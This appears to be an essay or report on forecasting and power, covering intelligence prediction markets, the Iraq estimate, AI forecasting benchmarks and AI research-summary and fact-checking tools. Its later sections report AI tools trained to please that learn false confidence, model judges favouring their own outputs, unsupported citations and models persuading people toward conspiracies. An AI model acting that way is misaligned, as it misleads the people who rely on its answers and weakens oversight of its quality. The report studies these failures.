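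In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepted messages. The evidence for this claim, which many people still repeat, is poor. In its research review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the consultancy Arb traced the claim to a comparison with the intelligence community's prediction market, where officials traded on a secret network. On 139 questions, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the officials' market.

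That method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and the researchers chose it after seeing how all their methods had performed. When the volunteers traded in their own prediction market, they did about as well as the officials. A plain average of their forecasts did notably worse. Much of the famous advantage therefore came from how the researchers combined the forecasts, and an agency could have done the same with its own analysts' forecasts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since corrected its website and says it has no data directly comparing superforecasters with intelligence analysts.

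Even a tie is surprising, though, because one side had access to secrets. It suggests that on questions that have clear answers within a few months, a newspaper or a parliament could get forecasts about as good as a government's. Tetlock and Mellers put the cost of the tournament at $5 million a year, against well over $5 billion for the intelligence agencies. The tie is much weaker evidence about questions that depend on a single hidden fact, such as whether a general has already received his orders.

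### Why hardly anyone used the forecasts

The officials' market opened in 2010 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who traded points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market was more accurate than the agencies' written analysis. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited it. The office that took over the market handed it back, no other agency wanted to run it, and its funding ended in 2020.

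The comparison with written analysis was difficult because the reports contained so few numbers. Experienced analysts had to read 41 reports and guess what probabilities the writers had meant for 99 events. At least two analysts made guesses for 83 of the events, and on 22 of those their guesses differed by 50 percentage points or more. Kent had found similar disagreement in 1951. But the analysts' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's. The reports seem to have contained good information that their wording obscured.

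Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the forecasts had so little effect. Of these, 60% mentioned office politics, 56% decision-makers' lack of interest, and 48% ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% thought the tools were too hard to use. The market gave a junior analyst's view the same standing as her boss's and created a record of who had been wrong. Managers who had built careers on their expertise had little reason to welcome either. Most interviewees already knew and liked such tools, so they may have been too quick to blame their colleagues.

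Some decisions should depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, though one interviewee said that big decisions rarely do. Suppose evacuating an embassy costs $10 million, and leaving people there when a war starts would cost $30 million. Evacuating is worth it if the chance of war is above one in three, so the embassy should stay open at 20% and close at 40%. But if leaving people there would cost $300 million, the embassy should close either way, and the interviewee would be right. Forecasters can't tell whether the difference matters unless officials explain what they are trying to decide.

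Several interviewees thought one powerful supporter could have saved the market, for example by asking to see its forecasts in the president's daily briefing, but nobody did. In late 2024, FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* was still urging the agencies to adopt crowd forecasting.

### Two versions of one estimate

In October 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on going to war, American intelligence agencies finished a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons. Within days, the CIA published a shorter version.

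In the secret version, the agencies introduced many conclusions with "we judge" or "we assess". The State Department's intelligence bureau explained why it saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Experts at the Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. In the public version, the CIA removed the bureau's dissent and most of the "we judge" phrases, and said only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public.

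Kent had wanted readers to take "we judge" to mean roughly "probably", or about a 75% chance. Analysts used the phrase more loosely by 2002, but on Kent's scale, deleting it raised the stated probability of a claim from about 75% to 100%.

Members of Congress could read the secret version, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past its five-page summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, did read it and voted against the war. He couldn't show voters the dissents, which the government didn't publish until July 2003, four months after the invasion.

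However, publishing the full estimate wouldn't have corrected the worst mistake. It also expressed high confidence that Iraq had continuing chemical and biological weapons programmes, but American inspectors found no stockpiles after the war. An honest summary would have weakened the case about nuclear weapons, which may have been the most frightening part, and left the rest unchanged.

The agencies responded to Iraq and to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with new standards for analysis. The standards cover how analysts reason and describe uncertainty, but don't require anyone to check whether forecasts come true. Applying them consistently is also hard. In *Better Together*, 15 people used the standards to rate 64 reports on invented problems, and individual ratings were unreliable, so the paper recommends averaging the scores of at least three people.

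In 2003 the Pentagon nearly opened a public prediction market, which might have let people see forecasts without relying on official summaries. Its research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded contracts on political, economic and military events in eight Middle Eastern countries, at prices everyone could see. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the plan as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. The project's website had helped their case, because its sample contracts included an assassination and the overthrow of Jordan's king. When the intelligence agencies opened their own market seven years later, they kept it secret, so the public couldn't see its forecasts.

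Such a market probably would not have been right about Iraq. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz noted in 2004 that traders on a betting exchange had also expected searchers to find weapons of mass destruction. The traders had seen the same public claims as everyone else, and they couldn't factor the State Department's objections into the price if they had never read them.

### Telling everyone about Ukraine

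Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States published much more of its intelligence. In early December 2021, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January, Britain named a politician it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government in Kyiv. In February, the United States warned that Russia might film a fake Ukrainian attack to justify an invasion.

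The main American forecast, that Russia would invade Ukraine, was right, and several allies had doubted it. France's top general told Le Monde afterwards that his country's intelligence services had thought Russia had too much to lose to attempt an invasion. American forecasts of what would happen next were much less accurate. Many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days.

The warnings didn't deter Vladimir Putin, who seems to have been badly informed about how hard Ukrainians would fight. They may have undermined some of Russia's excuses for war, and they probably helped Western governments agree on sanctions quickly, though nobody can know how quickly those governments would have acted without the warnings.

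A public forecast of war can also do harm by changing what people do before the event, like the news in Hirshleifer's example that arrives before people have bought insurance. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, played down the danger in public, and he told the Washington Post that August that openly preparing for war would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. His critics replied that if people had taken the threat seriously, they could have left or stored supplies.

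The US government still chose what to reveal. On 3 February a reporter asked the State Department's spokesman for evidence of the planned fake video, and the spokesman treated his own announcement as the evidence. But the public could see the troop buildup for themselves, because companies were selling satellite pictures of the Russian camps and Russians were posting videos of tanks on trains. People who distrusted US intelligence after Iraq didn't have to take the government's word that the troops were there.

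### What outsiders can find out

The British blogger Eliot Higgins founded Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, in July 2014. Days later a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. Russia denied any involvement. Bellingcat's investigators collected photos and videos of a missile launcher from social media and worked out their locations by matching buildings and roads. They traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade based in Kursk, and official investigators reached the same conclusion in 2018.

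Governments have sometimes stopped denying an act after it was exposed. For three days in January 2020, Iran denied shooting down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. By the time it admitted doing so, journalists and open-source investigators had verified a video of a missile hitting a plane, and Western leaders had said their intelligence pointed to a missile. But Russia has never admitted its part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence over the attack in 2022.

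Public material can show where a launcher was, but it rarely shows who gave the order. In 2023 the official investigators, relying on intercepted phone calls, said there were strong indications that Putin had approved sending the missile system, but not enough to prove it. Bellingcat has had to use private data too. In 2020 it and its partners named the Russian security officers who had trailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning, largely by using phone and travel records bought on Russia's black market. Corrupt Russian officials and phone company employees sold these records, so the same investigation might have failed against a better-run secret service.

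Even access to satellite images depends on the supplier's permission. In March 2025 the American government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a government system that supplied commercial satellite images, including Maxar's. A newsroom that relies on a few satellite companies could lose access to images of a war in the same way.

### Which side does AI help more?

AI is making it faster to work out where a photo was taken. In June 2025, Bellingcat tested 20 AI models on 25 travel photos and found that OpenAI's best models did this better than Google's image search. For a small newsroom, this can turn an afternoon's work into a few minutes. But AI also adds fakes to the public record. During the war between Israel and Iran that same month, BBC Verify found that the three most viewed fake videos it examined had more than 100 million views combined.

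Intelligence agencies can use AI on the same public material. SCSP's *Intelligence Innovation* (2024) urged American agencies to use more open and commercial data and to create an organisation dedicated to it. Agencies can also use AI on material nobody else has. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that drew on public and secret information and let analysts question simulated versions of foreign leaders. In March 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel's military was training a language model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations.

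The state probably gains most from these conversations. Suppose an agency intercepts a million calls a month and has enough staff to listen to 10,000. An AI system that can process all million gives the agency 100 times as much material without any new wiretaps. A newsroom with the same system can get through public videos faster, but it still has no access to the calls.

On the other hand, a newsroom doesn't need to know as much as the state to catch it lying. If a government denies that its launcher crossed a border, one well-verified photograph is enough to disprove the denial. So AI may help outsiders most with disproving official statements, and governments most with watching people and guessing what rivals intend. Forethought warns that AI can easily produce plausible theories about people's motives, but that public information may never show which theory is right. It suggests first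 building a track record on subjects where the truth soon comes out, such as company earnings.

So far, who gained from intelligence forecasts has depended more on who could choose what to release than on how accurate the forecasts were. The secret market was more accurate than the agencies' reports, but its accuracy changed almost nothing. The Iraq estimate was badly wrong, but it still helped a president win a vote for war, because the public saw only the more confident version. Accuracy mattered more over Ukraine, because a false alarm would have made allies doubt the next American warning. Even then, the forecast could persuade allies only because the United States shared it.

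Cheap forecasting tools give outsiders a second opinion, which they lacked in 2002. The best AI systems may now match superforecasters, although Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Even with such a system, a senator's staff in October 2002 would have had to base its forecasts on the CIA's public summary.

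## How unequal access to AI forecasting is now

Anyone with $8 can buy a forecast from FutureSearch that may be almost as good as a superforecaster's. A hedge fund or an AI company may have better forecasts, and how much power they give it depends on how much better they are.

### Have AI systems caught up with the best people?

In July 2026, superforecasters were still a fraction of a point ahead of Cassi's system on ForecastBench. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, luck would produce a lead at least that big about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The institute concluded that AI had probably matched superforecasters, but said the results didn't show that it had surpassed them.

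Half of ForecastBench's questions come from regularly updated data such as share prices. AI does best on these, and by July 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results. The other half come from prediction platforms, where Cassi's system had also just edged ahead of the superforecasters.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, thinks the comparison is unfair and gives its main reasons in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in mid-2024, answering many questions in little time and without teams. About eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment assigns at least 16 to a basic job and lets them update their answers. AI developers now know what kinds of questions to expect, which the superforecasters didn't. An AI system's lead can also be brief. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries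 ranked above the superforecasters on the data questions, but by mid-April three of them had fallen back.

The most serious of these problems is that the human forecasts are old, which the institute accepts makes the comparison less reliable every month. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

The forecasting platform Metaculus gets around this by giving people and AI the same new questions. Ten professional forecasters make up one team. The ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions make up the other, and they can't see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots score

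100 × ln(b/h),

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the humans gave it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. The last column of the table shows roughly what each average means: the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the humans had given it 70%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of a human 70% |
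|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the human team's summer lead over the bots, 0.26 points a question, was far from statistically significant. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

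The professionals and the bots didn't compete under quite equal conditions. Wilson (2026) explains in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that in the spring the professionals had three days to discuss each question, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could use slightly fresher news. De Neufville (2026) also writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI for research, so the bots may have tied with people who had AI helping them.

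Both tests consist mostly of questions about what will happen, but someone making a decision usually wants to know what would happen under each option, for example whether crime would rise if a city cut its police budget. The Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts still rated AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so people who can afford one probably still have an advantage on the questions that matter most for policy.

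### The forecast everyone can already read

When ForecastBench takes a question from a prediction platform, it gives entrants a recent price from that platform. Good Judgment asks whether the top systems are forecasting or mostly restating these prices. It points to an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measures how much each of 527 entries added beyond the market price. In August 2026, someone who just copied the market price would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index for these questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. But 442 of the entries did significantly worse than the market. With so many entries, a few will look good by luck, and after Dominus corrected for this, none did reliably better than the market.

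This is a little harsh on the two leaders. Other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before Dominus did the analysis, so there is a good case for testing them separately. When tested that way, each beats the market by more than luck would easily explain. The comparison also used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the question, so some entries may have lost only because the market had ten more days of news.

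The market price is still hard to improve on. ForecastBench ran its own basic AI models, which had no search tools, on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored higher still.

The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on American interest rate decisions going back to November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI did about as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. For example, before the September 2025 cut, they kept their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. The test covered few decisions, though, because the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times a year.

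When a question has a busy public market, anyone can read the price for free and get most of the information the best AI could give them. But most questions, including the one about the farmer's station, have no such market.

A rich firm can also combine a prediction market's public price with its own forecast. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* confirms that AIA Forecaster comes from Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater. On busy prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. Bridgewater could therefore forecast slightly more accurately than people who see only the price.

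### Chatbots, scaffolds and closed systems

People who type a question into an ordinary chatbot get a worse forecast than people who use a specialised system. In its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus found that the five best bots with scaffolds beat a plain bot using the same model by 5 to 11 points a question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold is worth around nine months of progress. The full range of 5 to 11 points gives 6 to 12 months.

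A difference of 8 points is like one side giving a 65% chance to something that later happens, while the other side gives it 70%. If the farmer used the chatbot and the developer used the specialised system, she might value her field at $230,000 and he might value it at $240,000. That $10,000 gap is a real advantage on one deal, but it is far smaller than the $60,000 gap in the original example.

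The gap may be closing. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated in July 2026 that general chatbots were 9 to 12 months behind the specialised systems, and by November he had cut this to about six months. Both are one person's rough estimates. In the tournaments, the best bot without a scaffold fell from 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th of 134 that autumn. It came 18th of 173 in spring 2026, about the same relative position. Scaffolds became more useful during 2025, and it isn't clear that they have become less useful since.

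Forecasting bots are easy to build. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026, including two of the top three. The bot in 11th place was open source, so anyone could copy it. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the time people spent building their bots barely correlated with their scores. The underlying model matters more, and Metaculus found that clever instructions couldn't make a weaker model forecast as well as the best ones.

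Open models weren't far behind closed ones in the spring. Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same instructions but different models or search tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points, and the Chinese open model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 7.2, though their margins of error overlapped. If forecasting scores improve by 0.9 points a month, the four-point gap would be four or five months of progress, but the rate and the gap come from slightly different scales.

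Specialised training can close some of the gap between open models and stronger ones. The startup Mantic trained an open OpenAI model on forecasting questions, and it then forecast as well as Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. Another startup, Lightning Rod, trained a small model that had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions (lower is better), while an open model seven times its size scored 0.211 without the training. Both companies used past questions, so information about the answers may have leaked into the test. But if the results hold up, a newspaper or a trade union could run a good forecaster without an AI company's permission.

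Other systems are harder to access. In July, FutureSearch was the only specialised forecaster Alexander knew of that was open to the public, and Preseen had a waiting list. Torchcast, whose entries led ForecastBench's early results that month, relies partly on models it trained itself. AI companies can also use their own new models before releasing them. If a company used each model for six months before release, and models improved by 0.9 points a month, it would be more than 5 points ahead of its customers.

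Public rankings can't show how big these private leads are, because they include only systems whose owners enter them. An investment fund with an unusually good forecasting system would have an obvious reason not to enter it. The rankings are therefore better evidence of what ordinary users can get than of how good the best system is.

### What more money buys

Running an AI several times on one question and averaging the answers usually helps, but the benefit soon runs out. Suppose each forecast misses the best possible estimate by an average squared error of 1, and the errors have a correlation of r. If the misses are as likely to be too high as too low, the average of n forecasts has a squared error of

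r + (1 − r)/n.

The table uses an invented but plausible r of 0.6 and a price of $8 a forecast.

| Forecasts averaged | Cost | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | 1.00 |
| 4 | $32 | 0.70 |
| 10 | $80 | 0.64 |
| 100 | $800 | 0.60 |

Spending an extra $24 removes 30% of the error, and spending another $768 removes only 10 percentage points more. The remaining error comes from mistakes that all the forecasts share, perhaps because they relied on the same newspaper article, so running the same system more times won't remove it. Some bot makers add xAI's Grok to their mix of models because its mistakes differ from the others'.

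The tournaments show a similar pattern. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, with a team of four doing best by a small margin. Larger teams did worse because they had to include weaker bots. In the summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

Spending more on each forecast seems to help, up to a point. Metaculus tested eight models with and without extra reasoning, and each did better with it. There would be only a 1 in 256 chance of that if extra reasoning made no difference. Among the winners of the autumn 2025 tournament, the 15 best bots spent about $1.40 a question, which almost anyone could afford, and those in the bottom half spent about $0.50. The more careful bot makers may also have spent more, so money might not explain all of the difference in performance.

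For accuracy on a single question, the two-firm model with diminishing returns seems more realistic than the one with constant returns. None of this evidence suggests that an $8,000 forecast would be much better than an $8 one.

But a rich user could spend the $8,000 on many related questions instead of one. Suppose a political party wants to know how ten uncertain events, such as a recession or a rival's resignation, would affect an election. Each event either happens or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. At $8 each, forecasts for all of them would cost $8,192. Alexander points out that nobody would ask people to do this, but an AI could do it with some extra computing. He says at least one company already tries something like it, though nobody has studied how well it works.

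A national party could afford this before every major decision, but a residents' group probably couldn't afford it once. Even if the gap in accuracy on any one question were tiny, the party would have considered a thousand possibilities that the residents hadn't. An AI that searches hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets has the same advantage. People with more money now seem to get many more answers, but only slightly better ones.

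Money also buys information. When Bridgewater's researchers removed AIA Forecaster's search tools in a live test, its Brier score became 3.6 times worse. Almost everyone can search the public web, so web search alone doesn't favour the rich, but the result suggests how much a firm might gain by adding data that nobody else can search.

### How much accuracy is left?

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of what happens is due to chance, which causes what they call "irreducible error", and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

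If forecasts can't get much more accurate than they are now, that would limit the richest buyers' lead and let ordinary users catch up. General chatbots are six months behind the best systems, so if those systems stopped improving, the chatbots would match them within six months.

De Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, doubts that AI forecasting is close to its ceiling. AI forecasters still fail to read some web pages that people read easily, and fixing that should improve their forecasts. They can also do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He used to think that human judgement would be hard to replace, but he now suspects that people often rely on it because a proper analysis would take too long.

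So far the results fit both views. The bots improved enormously between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then finished the summer almost exactly level with the professionals. They could be hitting a ceiling near the human level, or they could be improving steadily and happen to have reached that level this year. In July, Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

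To refute the prediction, AI would have to beat a well-organised human team using simple software, on new geopolitical questions, by a meaningful margin. ForecastBench's human forecasters did not work in teams, and many of Metaculus's questions are about topics such as car deliveries and petrol prices. The tournaments are also too small to detect a modest lead. Scores in the spring varied so much that Metaculus would need about 650 shared questions, instead of 99, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 2 points.

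A forecasting lead can be valuable even when it is far too small to detect. On Metaculus's scale, the Medallion fund's reported 50.75% success rate is a lead of only about 0.01 points per question over someone who always says 50%. So even if a limit on forecasting accuracy made AI useless for outguessing a parliament, AI could still have plenty of room to outguess other traders.

The best achievable accuracy also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the government builds half of all the railway stations it considers, and public documents don't indicate which half. Nobody who has only those documents can average a better Brier score than 0.25. A developer with a friend in the planning office might sort the proposals into those with a 90% chance of being built and those with a 10% chance, which would improve his average to 0.09. If AI gives everybody the best forecast that public evidence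 allows, private evidence becomes the main way to forecast better than others.

### Who gains most from the help?

AI should improve an ordinary person's forecasts much more than a superforecaster's. In 2024 the public's median forecast came second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd as AI systems overtook it. Someone who accepts a good system's forecast can now match its accuracy without years of practice.

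Weaker forecasters may not catch up so easily when they use AI as an adviser. Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and others gave some of their 991 participants a GPT-4 Turbo assistant, which made their forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. But the researchers found no consistent evidence that weaker forecasters gained more than stronger ones. The model is now very old, and a better one might narrow the gap by leaving less for the user to do.

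Evidence from other jobs is mixed on whether AI helps weaker performers catch up. Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors studied about 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled improved by around 30%, while the best hardly improved. In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses were already doing well increased their revenue and profits by about 15%, but those who were struggling did about 8% worse.

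The support agents' assistant suggested what to write to a customer, so a beginner could use its answer almost word for word. The business owners had to decide what to ask and which advice suited their shop. Forecasting has something in common with both cases. Anyone can copy a probability, but Good Judgment says AI is still poor at turning a complicated worry into a clear question. In its trials, AI wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or left unclear what would count as a yes. An experienced analyst would notice these flaws, but a beginner might miss them and pay $8 for a precise forecast on a flawed question.

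In early 2025, a Pew Research Center survey found that only 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. About half of those with a university degree had tried it, compared with 18% of those with no education beyond high school. AI use has since grown in every group, but the people who would gain the most from better forecasts may still be the least likely to ask for them.

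## Who controls AI tools that summarise research and judge arguments

Customers can catch a company that sells bad forecasts by comparing the forecasts with what happens, but a bad research summary is much harder to catch. For example, a school authority might ask an AI tool whether a reading programme works, and the tool might overlook two studies that found no benefit. If the authority buys the programme, reading scores will change slightly for many reasons, and the authority may never learn of the missing studies. An AI tool's judgment that a newspaper column misuses its statistics may also never be tested.

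People choose tools that summarise research or judge arguments by what they can see, such as clear writing, confidence and a long list of references, but a tool can have all of these and still be inaccurate. A small firm with a better summariser has no equivalent of the Brier score, which a forecasting firm can publish to prove that its forecaster is better. This gives more power to whichever supplier people already trust.

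### From a search to a summary

A systematic review is a research summary that follows rules fixed in advance, so that the reviewers can't pick only the studies they like. An AI tool can follow the same four stages:

1. Search: it turns the question into queries and collects papers that might be relevant, often thousands of them.
2. Screening: it checks each paper against rules about whom the study covered and what it tested.
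3. Extraction: it copies out the results, the number of participants and other details.
4. Synthesis: it combines the results and writes a conclusion.

When the results are numbers, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted average,

Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ,

where xᵢ is the effect that study i found and wᵢ is one divided by the variance of that estimate, so precise studies count for more. Suppose four equally precise studies found that the reading programme put children ahead by 4, 3, 0 and −1 months. The average is 1.5 months. If the last two appeared only as government reports, and the screening rules accept only journal articles, the average becomes 3.5 months. Nobody has falsified a number, but whoever wrote the rule has more than doubled the apparent benefit.

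AI is already very good at screening papers and extracting data for research reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) describes a system that kept 96.7% of the relevant papers when screening, while pairs of human reviewers kept 81.7%. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the humans. In two days, the system redid and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews. This would have taken people about 12 years of work.

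AI tools have done worse at searching for studies. Lau and Golder (2025) compared Elicit with the searches behind four published reviews. Elicit found about 40% of the relevant studies on average, while the original searches found about 95%. A user could not have told from Elicit's answers that most of the studies were missing. Elicit has changed since this comparison.

AI tools can also overgeneralise findings when they summarise research. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee examined 4,900 AI summaries. A typical error was changing "the drug helped patients in this trial" to "the drug helps patients". The odds of such overgeneralisation were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. Newer models may have improved, but the mistake is easy to overlook and makes a summary more pleasant to read.

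### Splitting an argument into claims

Forethought has sketched how a tool could check an argument as someone reads it. The tool would split the text into claims, including implied ones, and fetch the relevant passages from any works cited. It would then look for faults such as selective quotation or a buried assumption, estimate how serious each one is, and show the reader the few that matter most.

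To score a politician's record, the tool would also have to interpret vague statements. Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible meanings. Suppose a minister says crime rose sharply under the last government, and in fact violence barely changed but fraud soared. The tool might score the claim 0.2 if "crime" means violence and 0.9 if it means fraud. The minister gets 0.55 if the supplier weights the two meanings equally, and 0.34 if it puts 80% of the weight on violence. Both weightings are defensible. Forethought would let users choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects, but most people never change default settings.

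In tests, the accuracy of AI fact-checking depends heavily on the material a tool can retrieve. DeVerna and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The models did poorly alone, and searching the web helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the models' average score more than tripled. The models could apply a good fact-check but often couldn't find or produce one, so whoever chooses the articles they use largely decides the verdict.

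References don't solve the problem. Kevin Wu and colleagues checked medical answers from GPT-4o with web search in 2025 and found that the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its individual statements. A reader could discover this only by opening the sources, which is the work she hoped to avoid by using the tool.

### Training a tool to please

Training a tool on what its users like costs developers less than paying experts to judge thousands of summaries. Suppose the tool drafts a cautious answer and a confident answer to each question, and users prefer the confident one 55% of the time. If it is trained to win approval, it may learn to give the confident answer almost every time, even when the cautious one is right.

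Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for the general danger that a powerful tool can pull people's thinking away from the truth without anyone intending it or those people noticing. It worries most about conceptual questions. Its extreme example is a society that hands its future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreats ones that are, because it relied on bad reasoning that nobody could check.

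A developer might have a second AI check the first, but the two may share the same faults. AI judges also tend to favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 tended to score their own summaries of news articles above others that people considered equally good. A developer who used such a model to choose between a human summary and one of its own could reject the better summary, record the choice as an improvement, and train the next model on that choice.

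AI now also writes some of the material that these tools search. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles. A fact-checking tool could find three articles that agree because the same model wrote them. The paper, by researchers at Google, a major supplier of AI tools, also warns that people may eventually stop reviewing what AI produces.

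### The tool that arrived first

A mediocre tool can stay in use because comparing it with a better one takes a lot of work. Suppose a startup releases a service in 2027 that answers doctors' questions by summarising medical research. It gets 2% of its answers wrong because it misses some studies. That is better than a busy doctor could do alone, so thousands of clinics adopt it. Insurers start to accept its summaries as evidence for a treatment, and medical schools teach students to use it.

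In 2029 a rival releases a tool that gets only 0.5% of its answers wrong. A clinic that asks 1,000 questions a year would get 5 wrong answers from it, instead of the 20 it gets from its current tool. But the clinic doesn't know which 20 answers were wrong, so it doesn't know it has a problem. To find out, it could have experts check both tools on 100 questions. On average, they would find two mistakes from the old tool and half a mistake from the new one, so there is more than a one in four chance that the new tool won't make fewer mistakes in the check.

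When doctors ask the old tool whether they should switch, it replies that the evidence for the new one is limited, which is true, because hardly anyone uses it. The startup hasn't lied, and it has no commercial reason to make the answer more favourable to the new tool. Forethought expects trust lock-in to take this undramatic form, but a supplier with a political or commercial agenda could exploit the same position deliberately. Forethought adds that people worried about lock-in shouldn't stay out of the market for that reason, because some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway.

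Paywalls could strengthen that advantage. A tool without a subscription may be able to read only a paper's abstract, which can leave out side effects or disappointing results. Publishers have begun to sell AI companies access to their archives. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft that included an initial payment of $10 million, and said it expected more than $75 million from AI deals that year. An established supplier can afford such fees more easily than a university group with a better method. Some publishers also supply AI tools themselves. Elsevier sells one that answers questions from its own journals and books, so it can decide both who may read the research and how to summarise it.

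AI tools could spread the benefits of research more widely by making work in other languages easier to use. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues found that more than a third of the scientific documents on conservation published in 2014 weren't in English. A review team that reads only English would miss them all, but an AI tool can read most of them with little extra effort. That would help a ranger in Peru whose country's research rarely appears in English-language reviews, provided that the tool searches the journals that publish it.

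### Arguing for either side

A model that can find the weak points in an argument can also repair them, and the repaired argument may still be false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which more than 2,700 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Without its safeguards, the model was as good at strengthening the belief as at weakening it, and the developer's usual safeguards made little difference. A one-sentence instruction to use only accurate information had more effect, greatly reducing the model's ability to promote conspiracies. Users normally can't see the instructions a model has been given.

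People seem to be worse than AI at arguing for falsehoods. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better with true claims than with false ones, but AI persuaders didn't. If this holds more widely, true claims lose one of their advantages over false ones when AI does the arguing. More reassuringly, in the paper's other experiments AI had less success with falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth.

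*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. It measured how far the opinions of 76,977 British adults moved on a 100-point scale after each discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

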